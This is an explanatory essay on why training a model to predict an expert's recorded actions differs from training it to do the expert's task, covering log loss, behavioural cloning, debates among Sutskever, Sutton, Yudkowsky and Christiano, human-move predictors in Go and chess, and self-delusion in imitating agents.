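# The gap between predicting the outputs of intelligent agents and performing the tasks those agents perform

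## What it means to predict an agent and to perform its task

Predicting what an intelligent agent will do is a different task from doing the agent's work. Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict the next piece of text in an enormous archive of human writing. People then use these models to write programs or run errands on a computer, where success depends on whether the program works and the errand gets results. Researchers disagree about how far training in prediction prepares a system for such work and what it leaves out.

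Suppose a firm that services heat pumps has ten years of job notes from its best technician. Each note lists the customer's complaint, the readings he took, what he did next and how the machine responded. The firm trains a model on the notes until it predicts his next entry well. Then it connects the model to a robot arm and a multimeter and sends it to a house where the compressor hums but will not start. The arm now carries out the model's predictions, which had no effect on any heat pump during training.

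### The score for prediction

Developers usually score prediction by *log loss*, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what came next. If the technician's next entry is "tested capacitor", a model that gave this entry a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, using natural logarithms. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Losses add up along a note, so three entries with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 have a total loss of 1.02. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss over all the notes. Since the notes are a fixed record that the model cannot influence, this is a *static prediction objective*, and a model with no other training is a *predictor*. Practitioners call a language model that has had only this training on text a *base model*.

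The technician is not perfectly predictable. When a compressor hums, he might test the capacitor on 80% of jobs and the contactor, the relay that switches the power, on the other 20%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities averages a loss of 0.50, the lowest possible. One that gives each test 50% averages 0.69. The difference of 0.19 is the second model's *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* from the technician. It is the average, over the tests he actually chooses, of the logarithm of the ratio of his probability to the model's, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The firm cannot compute it because nobody knows the technician's true probabilities. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that practitioners therefore use cross-entropy, which they can estimate from data and which is never smaller than the KL divergence.

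During training, the model predicts the fifth entry of a note from the four entries the technician actually wrote, even if the model would have written different ones. Engineers call this *teacher forcing*. Training penalizes a bad guess, but the model doesn't use that guess as input for later predictions.

### The score for work

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by rewarding results, a *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Its *return* is the total reward it collects over a task. If the firm assigns a reward of 1 when the heat pump still runs a month later and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the share of jobs that succeed.

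A model that predicts the technician's actions is already a policy in this formal sense. Training a policy by having it predict an expert's recorded actions has the name *behavioural cloning*. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set out the terms of the exercise: the recorded jobs carry no rewards, the learner never observes the reward function by which people will judge it, and nobody assumes that the expert is any good. The two scores look like this:

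- log loss = the average, over *the technician's* jobs, of the sum of −log(probability the policy gave to his action);
- expected return = the average, over *the policy's own* jobs, of the sum of rewards.

The formulas add up different things. They also average over different jobs, which is easier to miss.

A model can score better on prediction and worse on the task. Suppose that on one job in ten the technician forgets to discharge the capacitor before touching it. Log loss is lowest for a model that gives this lapse a probability of 10%. A model that gave it a probability of zero would never forget, so it would be the safer worker, but its log loss would be infinite the first time the lapse appeared in the notes.

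The firm could instead use *outcome training*, which is reinforcement learning, or something like it, on the scored results of the model's own actions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the usual procedure to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). The model receives a problem and takes thousands of actions or steps of thought, perhaps hundreds of thousands, before it proposes a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that score becomes the training signal for every action the model took. In this basic form, the model learns nothing until it has proposed a solution.

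### From predictor to agent

A predictive model can perform a task without further training. Software around the model, its *harness*, feeds it the complaint and the readings and samples an action from the model's probabilities. The arm performs the action. The harness then adds the action and the machine's response to the note and runs the model again. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent "induced" from a predictive model, which takes whatever action the model predicts a capable agent would take. Its example is a model that can play chess because it can predict a grandmaster's moves.

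The technician wrote every training note in full, but from this point the model writes half of this one, and the heat pump responds to the model's actions instead of his. A wrong guess stays in the note, the contactor that the arm needlessly removed stays out, and the next prediction starts from a situation the technician might never have created. Because there is no true next entry to compare with the guess, log loss can't be computed, and the model can be judged only by whether the heat pump runs.

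Douglas and colleagues argue that in most cases, a model's ability to predict a capable expert does not yield a comparably capable agent. "Most cases" is a broad claim for a paper whose demonstrations use simple models on toy games. They also argue that a larger model with more of the same data would not fix the faults they study. One of these is self-delusion, in which a model treats its own action as evidence of facts that only the recorded agent knew. Foster and colleagues prove that a cloned policy's return approaches the expert's as demonstrations accumulate, provided that the policies available in training include the expert's own and that the learner observes the same situations the expert did. The two results are compatible because self-delusion arises when the second condition fails. For example, a model trained on a technician's notes does not observe what the technician did if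 he heard the compressor and smelled the burnt winding but recorded neither.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who objects that a language model "only predicts the next word" may be making any of three claims. The first is that the loss measures something other than success at the task. The second is that the trained model therefore lacks something the task requires. The third is that this lack shows in what the model does. People who raise the objection often establish the first claim and then assume the other two.

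The claim about scoring is close to true by definition, but it matters in practice. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task and tested them by Best-of-N, a method that draws N answers from the model and keeps the best. They found that a model's predictions, as measured by cross-entropy, could improve while its Best-of-N success fell. They attribute this to cross-entropy being an average, whereas Best-of-N depends on whether the model gives rare good answers a reasonable probability, a property they call *coverage*.

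Suppose the heat pump technician cured a symptom with a common remedy 95% of the time and with a rare one 5% of the time. Model A gives each remedy half the probability he did and assigns the remaining half to nonsense, so its KL divergence from him is 0.69. Model B gives the rare remedy a thousandth of the probability he did and assigns everything else to the common one. Its KL divergence is about 0.30, which makes it a much better predictor than A. But in a house where only the rare remedy works, if each model gets ten attempts, A finds it about 22% of the time and B about 0.05% of the time.

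The claim about ability does not follow from any of this. Nobody scored the model on diagnosis, but diagnosis helps it predict. If a note records 24 volts at the thermostat and none at the relay, a model that can infer that the wire between them is broken will give a high probability to "replaced control wire". A model that cannot will spread probability across more repairs and incur a higher loss. So a model may acquire an ability that training does not directly reward, because the ability improves its predictions. Chen and colleagues offer a theoretical counterpart. Their main result is that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage even where the cross-entropy stays poor, provided the training data contained good answers.

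Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) argues that inferring what a system can do from how it is scored confuses two levels. Evolution selected human beings for survival and reproduction, yet a person working through an equation thinks about neither. One level down, on a theory that neuroscientists increasingly favour, the brain organises itself by predicting its next sensory input, but the person doesn't feel that he is predicting anything. Finding out what goes on inside a system therefore requires examining it, as well as knowing what it was trained on. Alexander cites research at the AI company Anthropic on how the model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is literally next-token prediction. The researchers found that Claude tracks its position in the line along helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space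 and makes comparisons by rotating them, a process very different from looking up which word tends to follow which.

The evolutionary comparison supports less than it seems to, however, because evolution selected animals by outcomes. An ancestor that went looking for water and found it lived to breed, so selection could favour exploration directly. A text predictor's score never improved because of anything it brought about in the world. Alexander's argument shows that the objective does not determine the mechanism, but it does not establish that learning to predict text will produce the ability to explore, adopt goals or break down a vague assignment.

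### Sutskever and Sutton

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the most ambitious case for prediction in his first interview with Patel, in March 2023. Asked whether next-token prediction could surpass human performance, he answered that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. He argued that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape the statistics of what they write, so a model that captures those statistics thoroughly must learn something about what lies behind them. If such a model is asked what a person of great insight and capability would do, he said, it may extrapolate from ordinary people to someone who never existed, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". On this view, the firm could ask its model what a technician better than any it has employed would do.

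Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, rejects nearly all of this. In the interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, he argued that language models mimic people, who have a model of the world, but that mimicking them is not the same as having one. He said the models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. When Patel proposed that next-token prediction was itself a goal, Sutton replied, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." He argued that without a goal, nothing makes one thing to say better than another, so there is no truth for a model's supposed knowledge to be about. Patel objected that a language model further trained with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad, and surely had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton agreed that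 it could have a goal there, but he considered mathematics a special case, closer to computation, because the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from the world.

Sutton is right that the log loss does not mark any action as good, but that is not enough to support his conclusion about ability. The heat pump technician's notes record both the interventions and what the machine did after each one, so a model that predicts whole notes must also predict consequences. The model sees only the consequences of the technician's actions, in situations the technician chose to create. This is a real restriction, but a much less serious one than having no model of what will happen.

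Sutskever's argument depends on the word "well". A good enough predictor would have to capture whatever produced the text, but any actual model falls short of that, and it can reduce its loss a great deal by learning shallower regularities before it needs the deep ones. Sutskever has since shifted his emphasis. In November 2025 he told Patel that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he regarded as the most fundamental problem with them. Those models had also had plenty of outcome training, so his remark isn't about prediction alone.

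### When an ability or a lack stays hidden

Behaviour is a poor guide to a model's ability because a model can seem more or less capable than it is. If a few common faults account for most call-outs, a model that has memorised their remedies and understands nothing will have a good record until an unusual fault turns up. A model can also give a worse answer than it is capable of. In an earlier essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander retells the story of a user who asked a base model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a smart one. The model had been continuing a text, and nothing in the first prompt made a good answer the likely continuation. This is only an anecdote, but it is what one would expect of a system trained to produce likely text rather than correct answers.

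Alexander gives another example, this one about acting. A person whose job was to predict the text of a manuscript as accurately as possible might phone the librarian at Oxford and ask what is written in it. GPT doesn't do this, though it could probably explain how to make the call. Likewise, the firm's model might write perfect instructions for calling the manufacturer's helpline, but call it only at points where the technician's notes would have had him call.

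### Models in use today

Few people now use a pure predictor. For The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), Kelsey Piper ran GPT-2, a small, old base model. She asked who was president in 1880, and the model continued her sentence with an invented political career. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, it produced a rambling story about a Mrs. Taylor and some old documents, because a base model treats an instruction as text to continue. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have since gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what the prompt requests, and then through a great deal of reinforcement learning. Sutskever thought in late 2025, based on what he had read on Twitter, that companies were already using more computation for reinforcement learning than for the original training in prediction.

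Piper probably overstates the case when she concludes that almost all of the intelligent behaviour people see comes from the later stages of training. The model she examines is weak for its kind, as she admits, so some of the contrast is due to size. Chen and colleagues also report a common view among researchers that later training succeeds only where the base model already gives good answers some probability. If so, prediction would deserve much of the credit.

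One reader commented beneath the article that all such models are still next-token predictors, and that tuning merely shifts the distribution. This is mechanically correct, since a deployed model still outputs a probability for every possible next token, but tuning can change what that probability means. Suppose the firm's model attempts ten thousand repairs on a test bench, and the firm reinforces whatever ended in a running machine. Before this training, the model's probability of 0.8 for "test the capacitor" was a forecast of what the technician would do. The training raises or lowers that probability according to the results of the repairs, so it is no longer a forecast of what anyone would do.

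## Is predicting an agent harder than being one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that predicting an agent is harder than being one. Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, was thinking of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, which was trained on text from the internet. Many people assume instead that a predictor can't become more capable than its sources. On that view, a model trained on the heat pump technician's notes could at best match the technician, since log loss doesn't reward it for being better.

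### Yudkowsky's argument

He begins with text that is easy to write and very hard to predict. A *hash function* turns a piece of text into a string of characters that looks random. A computer can calculate the hash almost instantly, but for a good function the only way to recover the text is to try one text after another until the hashes match. Suppose someone publishes a list of hashes, each followed by the eight random letters that produced it. The person who made the list started with the letters, but a model reading it has to predict them from the hash. If the model can't reverse the function, it has to spread its probability over about 209 billion possible strings, and its log loss is about 26 for each entry. A model that could reverse the function would have a loss near zero, although the person who made the list couldn't reverse it. Similarly, it takes little skill to multiply the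 primes 89 and 97 and write "8633, 89, 97", but a model that has read only "8633" has to find the factors.

Yudkowsky admits that no GPT will do this for large primes. He uses the lists to show that a predictor may benefit from more intelligence than the writer had. He adds that predicting a particular text is generally harder than producing a realistic one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects in the comments that this depends on who chooses the beginning of the text. A system that is given the hash must also reverse the hash function to complete the entry convincingly.

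Ordinary text often resembles the lists, because people write down things they found out by looking. Scientists who report an experiment already know the results, but the model has to predict them from the description of the method. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an essay from mid-2026, retells an example that Yudkowsky devised with Nate Soares, in which doctors keep case histories of a new disease that none of them understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later has a fever. The doctor only has to take his temperature, but a model needs something close to a theory of the disease to predict the fever reliably.

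Yudkowsky argues that a person can make an error without any insight into it, but someone predicting which error he will make has to know him well. Yudkowsky imagines asking such a predictor to act the part of this person. She would guess his errors and perform them, but guessing correctly wouldn't make her as error-prone as he is.

He adds that people spend hours composing text that the model has to predict in a fixed number of computing steps, which he puts at about 200. In another of his examples, someone asks you for random words and you make some up. A mind that gave the last word a probability of 20% would have had to model you in great detail, while you just said what came into your head. He concludes that GPT's training task is harder than being a human. Since it is also a different task, he thinks it would be surprising if GPTs came to think as people do.

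If a firm hires the actress to play its technician, she will faithfully reproduce the technician's errors. The firm benefits from her greater ability only if something induces her to stop imitating the technician.

### Harder by what standard?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed that predicting internet text doesn't cap a model at human intelligence, but he rejected Yudkowsky's argument for this. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he wrote that comparing the difficulty of GPT's task with that of being a human looked to him like a "type error". Being a human is a level of performance, while predicting text is a task that a model can do badly, well or perfectly, so comparing them fairly requires specifying how well the model predicts.

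Kulveit's candidate for a human task is predicting the activity of the light receptors in one's retina, since part of what a brain does is predict its sensory input. To do this perfectly, a person would have to understand everything that ever affects what they see, which for a physicist at a particle collider includes the particles. Without a limit on performance, this task is as hard as predicting text. With realistic limits, neither is clearly harder. People predict their sensory input well enough to live as people but would fail at predicting text as well as GPT-4 does, and GPT-4 would fail at the human task. Kulveit pointed out that his phone isn't superior to him just because it can store a random 50,000-digit number and he can't.

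Christiano made a similar point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a player who guesses still wins a third of the time, which is far easier than proving the theorem. Christiano thought that reaching GPT-4's actual loss was probably much easier than matching humans at the human task.

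Kulveit raises a separate objection about the random words. He roughly divides a person's errors into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to simulate the process that produced it, which makes the predictor more like the person than Yudkowsky suggests. Predicting a random error is like predicting lottery numbers. Doing so would lower the loss, but a system with limited resources would do better to use them elsewhere.

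Yudkowsky replied that he had been answering people who say that training on human text can't produce abilities beyond those in the text. He had meant only that being a human isn't enough to solve GPT's task. In a later exchange on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader explained that at a human level of ability, the *gradient* (the direction in which a small change to the model lowers its loss) still points towards greater ability. Another reader remarked that the same holds for practically every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he had meant. Kulveit had never disputed this claim, but he maintained that the sentence comparing the two tasks was a bad argument for it.

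Read this way, the argument is sound and refutes the claim of a ceiling. It is also much weaker than the "naked mathematical truth" that Yudkowsky announced. If it applies to the digits of pi, it isn't a special fact about prediction, and it doesn't establish how much ability a particular loss requires. It also doesn't show that training will find the abilities that would lower the loss. In the list of hashes, a model with half of a method for reversing the function may predict no better than a model with none of it, so training has no small improvements to build on.

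Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict people or *by* predicting them, which can't be answered from the loss alone. He suggested asking a model for the outcome of a news story, and then asking it to predict a person who reasons about the story step by step. If the second request produces the better answer, part of the model's ability comes from copying steps of human thought that happen to work. He expected models to have both kinds of ability, and thought copying would be more useful for most economically valuable tasks. A model that predicted perfectly would have almost no use for copying, but he expected AI to transform the world well before models reached that point.

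### When the best imitation is to fail

Christiano also described a case in which prediction requires *less* than the task does. In *Against mimicry*, on the website Arbital, he examined a proposal for safe AI, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does that. The proposal is attractive because the copycat should never do anything its user wouldn't do. Christiano answered many of the usual objections, such as that the user may not be very good at the task, and then raised one he thought was serious.

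Suppose a person teaches a robot to stack blocks by demonstrating. He succeeds on 95% of trials, in about 3 seconds, and on the rest the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can knock them over in a way that is nearly indistinguishable from the person's failures. Christiano pointed out that the robot then imitates the person best by failing every time.

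Suppose the robot always has a 0.001 probability of a fast success. This example uses a nonzero probability because at zero the robot's log loss would be infinite, whatever else it did.

| | Fast success | Slow success | Failure | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Robot that fails | 0.001 | 0 | 0.999 | 6.56 |
| Robot that stacks slowly | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 6.71 |

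The losses are in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. For the failing robot, the sum is −0.95 × ln 0.001 − 0.05 × ln 0.999. The useful robot scores worse because it puts 0.95 of its probability on stacking slowly, which the person never does, while the failing robot puts nearly all of its probability on failing, which the person does on 5% of trials. The gap is only 0.15 nats, but an optimizer minimizing the loss would still move from a robot that does the job to one that almost never does. This ranking isn't specific to log loss. The failing robot does the same thing as the person on 5.1% of trials and the useful one on 0.3%, and an observer would also find the failing robot harder to tell from the person.

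If the score ignores time and records only whether the blocks ended up stacked, the order reverses. The slow robot's loss falls to 0.20 and the failing robot's stays at 6.56. But somebody who knows what the stack is for has to decide that seven seconds don't matter, and the demonstrations don't contain that decision. Christiano's remedy is to fall back on maximization, for instance by having a person rate how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour and training the robot to raise the rating. He called this a sensible response but still hoped to fix direct imitation, because maximization may bring its own problems.

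With enough demonstrations and a close enough approximation to ideal prediction, a learner would acquire everything the person does that it is capable of learning, provided that it can produce the person's behaviour. Foster and colleagues needed the same condition to prove that a cloned policy approaches its expert. A defender of imitation who blames the robot's failure on too little data or too crude a method is assuming that this condition holds. Christiano's robot does not meet it, because its arm is too slow to reproduce the person's behaviour however many demonstrations it is given.

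Language models face this problem too, even though typing is easy, because the person who wrote a text may have worked things out off the page. Suppose the heat pump technician computes on a calculator that a system is 340 grams short of refrigerant, and writes only "added 340 g". A model that could reach this figure only by writing out the calculation would find no calculation in the notes to imitate. It would get the lowest loss by immediately spreading its probability over plausible figures, but if it did the technician's job that way, it would add the wrong amount on most jobs. Yudkowsky presents the shortage of computing steps as a reason for a model to become cleverer than the writer. Where the model can't become clever enough, it gets a lower loss by guessing immediately than by working out the correct answer slowly.

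### Go

Games are useful for testing both arguments because one can measure separately how often a program predicts a person's move and how often it wins. The classic comparison comes from AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves of human experts. It then trained this network further on games the program played against itself, adjusting it towards winning "rather than maximizing predictive accuracy" (Silver, 2016).

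The next version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from its own games, playing 4.9 million in three days. For comparison, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict human moves on the online server KGS (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). In professional games, the human-trained network's top choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-trained network. The human-trained player was also stronger at first, but the self-trained one was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

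So the human-trained network was better at predicting experts' moves but worse at playing. It was probably also worse at predicting who would win the professional games. According to the manuscript's text, it was better at this too, but the manuscript's table gives it a larger prediction error, 0.207 compared with 0.177 for the self-trained network.

The gap was five percentage points. A network trained without any human games picked the professional's move in about half of all positions, and a larger one trained for 40 days did so in 51.3%. Much of the ability to predict a good player is therefore skill at the game. The rest is presumably knowledge of human habits and preferences, which a program can win without.

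Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about prediction. First, AlphaGo Zero chose its moves with a search that tried out continuations. The final version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Second, the self-trained network also learned by prediction. Its training loss included the cross-entropy between its own move probabilities and those that the search arrived at, which were usually better. A log loss is therefore compatible with superhuman play if what the network predicts keeps improving. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", but the constraint they had removed was the reliance on human games, not the use of prediction. Go players who want a program that plays like a person still need a different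 network, and *Matilda* (2026) names one that David Wu trained in 2024 to predict human moves at a chosen strength and from a chosen era.

### Chess

Chess engines have played far better than the best people since about 2005. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested how well engines predict the moves of ordinary players. They sorted players on the website Lichess into nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, and drew 10,000 games from each. They then ran 15 versions of the engine Stockfish, each with a different limit on how far it could look ahead. The strongest versions were the best predictors at almost every level, even for fairly weak players, who played far worse than those versions did.

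This gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that ability helps a predictor, but ability alone isn't enough to predict people well. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine networks, called Maia, each to predict the moves of players in one rating band, and let them play without looking ahead. Maia predicted people's moves much more accurately than Stockfish did, or than Leela, an engine that learned from self-play. Each Maia predicted best near the ratings it had trained on. Unlike Stockfish, Maia had learned what mistakes people of a given strength make, though that knowledge is of little use for beating them.

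A later version, Maia-2, is something like Yudkowsky's actress. *Playing Dumb* (2026), which studies how Maia-2 simulates players of different skill, describes it as a single network that receives the position and both players' ratings, grouped into 11 categories. The rating changes how the network processes the board, and the network is trained to match human play at that rating, including the mistakes. The same network plays a beginner's blunder at one setting and a 2000-rated player's reply at another. Its blunders at a low setting don't mean it can't play better, at least up to the level of the best players in its data.

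Real predictors seem to reach a limit on how many human errors they can predict. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-3, which *Matilda* describes as the most accurate predictor of human chess moves so far. It improved on the previous best by only 1.2%, and its accuracy for low-rated players appears to level off at around 50%. Its developers explain that such play is unsophisticated and easy to model but inconsistent. Earlier researchers gained four to five percentage points by tuning Maia to individual players, but *Matilda* reports that this took at least 5,000 games per player and didn't work with about 1,000. These figures support Kulveit's position. Unrecorded signs, such as a player's mood, may precede a blunder, but with the data available most of the remaining error looks random.

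In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader called titotal proposed a different test. A future GPT trained only on human chess games would learn to play *human* chess, so Stockfish would crush it. Another reader, Tom Shlomi, answered that texts often state an outcome before the events that led to it. If the training games named the winner first, one could prompt the model with "White wins" and get superhuman play. Probability theory makes this doubtful. By Bayes' rule, the prompt multiplies the probability of each move by P(win | move) / P(win), which can't exceed 1 / P(win). If White wins half of such games, the prompt can raise the probability of a brilliant move that one player in a thousand finds to at most two in a thousand. A prompt specifying a less likely victory would have a larger effect, but the model would have fewer such games to learn from.

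Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, later ran an experiment much like titotal's. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict Lichess games character by character, without giving them the board or the rules. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. They then varied the *temperature*, a setting that determines how a program chooses from the model's probabilities. At temperature 1, the program picks each move with the probability the model assigns it, and near zero it nearly always picks the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, higher than any player they were trained on.

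Zhang and colleagues also prove that a perfect predictor can't do this at temperature 1. Suppose that each of k players is equally likely to have made the recorded move in any position. The predictor with the lowest log loss then plays the average of their probabilities, so its expected return is the average of theirs:

R(predictor) = [R(player 1) + … + R(player k)] / k ≤ R(best player)

This states the common assumption about ceilings exactly, along with the condition under which it holds. Lowering the temperature can let a network play better than the players it predicts, because choosing the most probable move works like taking a majority vote. Suppose every player finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six blunders, each 10% of the time. The best predictor plays the right move 40% of the time and has a log loss of 1.75. At a temperature near zero, the same network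 always plays the right move, but its log loss as a predictor of these players is practically infinite. If the players instead share a misconception and 60% of them make the same blunder, the network always plays that blunder.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players make less varied errors, so a vote among them corrects fewer of those errors. They found that the data became less varied as the rating limit rose, but they had only three datasets and could measure variety only in positions that occur often, mostly openings and endgames. A rating of 1500 also isn't very high, since the average on Lichess was 1525 when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg described the site. Titotal was right that Stockfish would easily beat such a model, but wrong that the model must play like its sources. Zhang and colleagues caution that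 removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

Their proof leaves another way past the ceiling, because people write more about some subjects than others. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this *skill selection*. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each correctly answer every question in their own field and 20% of those in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If 90% of the text on each field comes from its expert, a perfect predictor of the combined text scores 92% at temperature 1. The firm could benefit in the same way by adding notes from a colleague who mostly repairs a different make of heat pump.

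Abreu and colleagues tested such effects on GPT-2 with text about an invented world, written by simulated experts who held both true and false beliefs about it. In the voting experiment, each expert got only 20% of the facts right, and their errors were independent. A model trained on text from 100 experts answered over 80% of queries correctly when it gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. The paper also describes *skill generalization*, in which a model answers a question that none of the experts could. If one expert knows where a person was born and another knows who governs that place, a model can combine the two facts, provided that combining facts is simpler to learn than memorising every answer. The model still depends on facts that somebody had written down.

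Being good at predicting an agent therefore doesn't guarantee being good at its task, or vice versa. Predicting a weak player's moves, including his blunders, takes knowledge that isn't needed to win, while winning takes moves he would rarely play. The heat pump firm's technician wrote all the notes, but that doesn't prove the arm can't do repairs better than he does.

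## When a predictor treats its own actions as evidence

Even the best possible predictor of a person can also do worse work than that person. Suppose the heat pump technician smells a burnt winding, leaves the smell out of his note, and writes "replaced compressor". In the notes, the machine almost always runs after this entry. Because the model gives this action some probability, the arm will sometimes replace a compressor when nobody has smelled anything. The model then predicts that the machine will run as confidently as it would for the technician, although the winding may be fine and the fault somewhere else. This is self-delusion, since the model has treated its own action as evidence of a burnt winding.

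### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a game with two boxes. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. The record shows only which box the expert opened and what was inside, so about half of the entries are "box 1, prize" and the rest are "box 2, prize".

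The best predictor of this record gives each box a probability of 1/2. After reading which box the expert opened, it gives the prize a probability of 1. Both predictions are correct. Suppose someone then uses the predictor to play the game without telling it the arrangement. It picks box 1 at random, and the harness adds "box 1" to the record. The predictor again gives the prize a probability of 1, although the correct probability is now 1/2.

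Bayes' rule shows where the error comes in. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize and *a* the number of the box that the player opens. To find the probability that the prize is in box 1, one multiplies the probability of each arrangement by the chance that the player would open box 1 under it, and divides by the total. For the expert, this gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

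The zero is the expert's chance of opening box 1 when the prize is in box 2. The predictor, however, opens box 1 half the time wherever the prize is, so for its own choice the correct calculation is

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

The *do* comes from the mathematical theory of causation, in which it marks an action as an *intervention*. The first probability is calculated from only the recorded games in which the expert opened box 1. For the second, one imagines going through all the games, leaving the prize where it is, and making the player open box 1. This cuts the link between the action and its usual causes but keeps the links between the action and its results, so opening the box still reveals what is inside. As Ortega and colleagues put it, an agent can't learn from its own actions, only from their effects. They mention a parallel in the brain,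 which sends its sensory system a copy of each motor command. One hypothesis is that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

We can't tell from the record which calculation is correct. Suppose a stagehand waits until the player has chosen a box and then puts the prize in it. These games leave exactly the same record as the expert's, but a player who opens box 1 at random should be certain of the prize. Ortega and colleagues conclude that evaluating an intervention requires knowing what causes what.

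Douglas and colleagues give the example of a stock trader who can tell, from intuition or private data, whether a stock is about to rise or fall. The trader buys or sells accordingly and always makes a profit. A model that sees the trades but not the private data learns that buying leads to profit and so does selling. When it trades, it picks one at random, predicts a profit every time, and loses half the time. It would also not pay for information before trading, since it already expects a profit.

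### A slot machine with five arms

A player who finds the frog learns that it was the wrong box, but in a longer game a self-delusion may persist despite bad results. Ortega and colleagues used a slot machine with five arms. One arm pays out on 75% of pulls and each of the others on 25%. The recorded expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%.

Suppose a model that imitates this expert begins by pulling arm 3 and gets nothing. Under the stated probabilities, its belief that arm 3 is the best changes as follows:

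| | Own pull as evidence | Own pull as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the pull | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Effect of the pull on the odds against each other arm | × 6 | × 1 |
| Effect of getting nothing | × 1/3 | × 1/3 |
| Probability after the pull | 1/3 | 1/13 |

The 6 is 0.6 divided by 0.1, because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one. The 1/3 is 0.25 divided by 0.75. A model that treats its own pull as evidence therefore becomes more confident in an arm that has just failed, and more likely to pull it again.

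In two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues print for this model, it settled on a wrong arm. In one, it pulled the wrong arm 19 times out of 20 and collected five rewards, the normal rate for a bad arm. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms early on and mostly pulled the best one by the end of all three runs. Six short runs can only illustrate the point, and they look more regular than they should. No arm ever has a probability above 0.6 in this model, so 19 identical pulls out of 20 should almost never happen. The calculation in the table doesn't depend on the runs.

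Treating past actions as interventions also produces a known method for such games, *Thompson sampling*. The model randomly draws a hypothesis about which arm is best, weighting each hypothesis by its current probability, then acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true. Ortega and colleagues report that this converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions.

### When the problem disappears

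Self-delusion requires that the expert acted on something the predictor can't observe. If the predictor can see where the prize is, or can work it out from its other observations, it opens the right box, and both calculations give the same answer.

The problem shrinks gradually between these cases. Suppose each game has a label naming the prize box, and the label is right 90% of the time. The expert ignores it because he knows the answer. A predictor that imitates him opens the labelled box in 90% of games and the other box in 10%, so it wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, though it predicts a win every time. With a label that is right 99% of the time, it wins 98%. Ortega and colleagues accept that observations in many domains may be informative enough to make the effect negligible. The heat pump firm could reduce the effect by having the technician measure and record the resistance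 of every winding, provided the arm takes the same measurement.

More notes of the old kind wouldn't reduce it, which distinguishes self-delusion from accumulating errors, since those fade as the predictions become exact.

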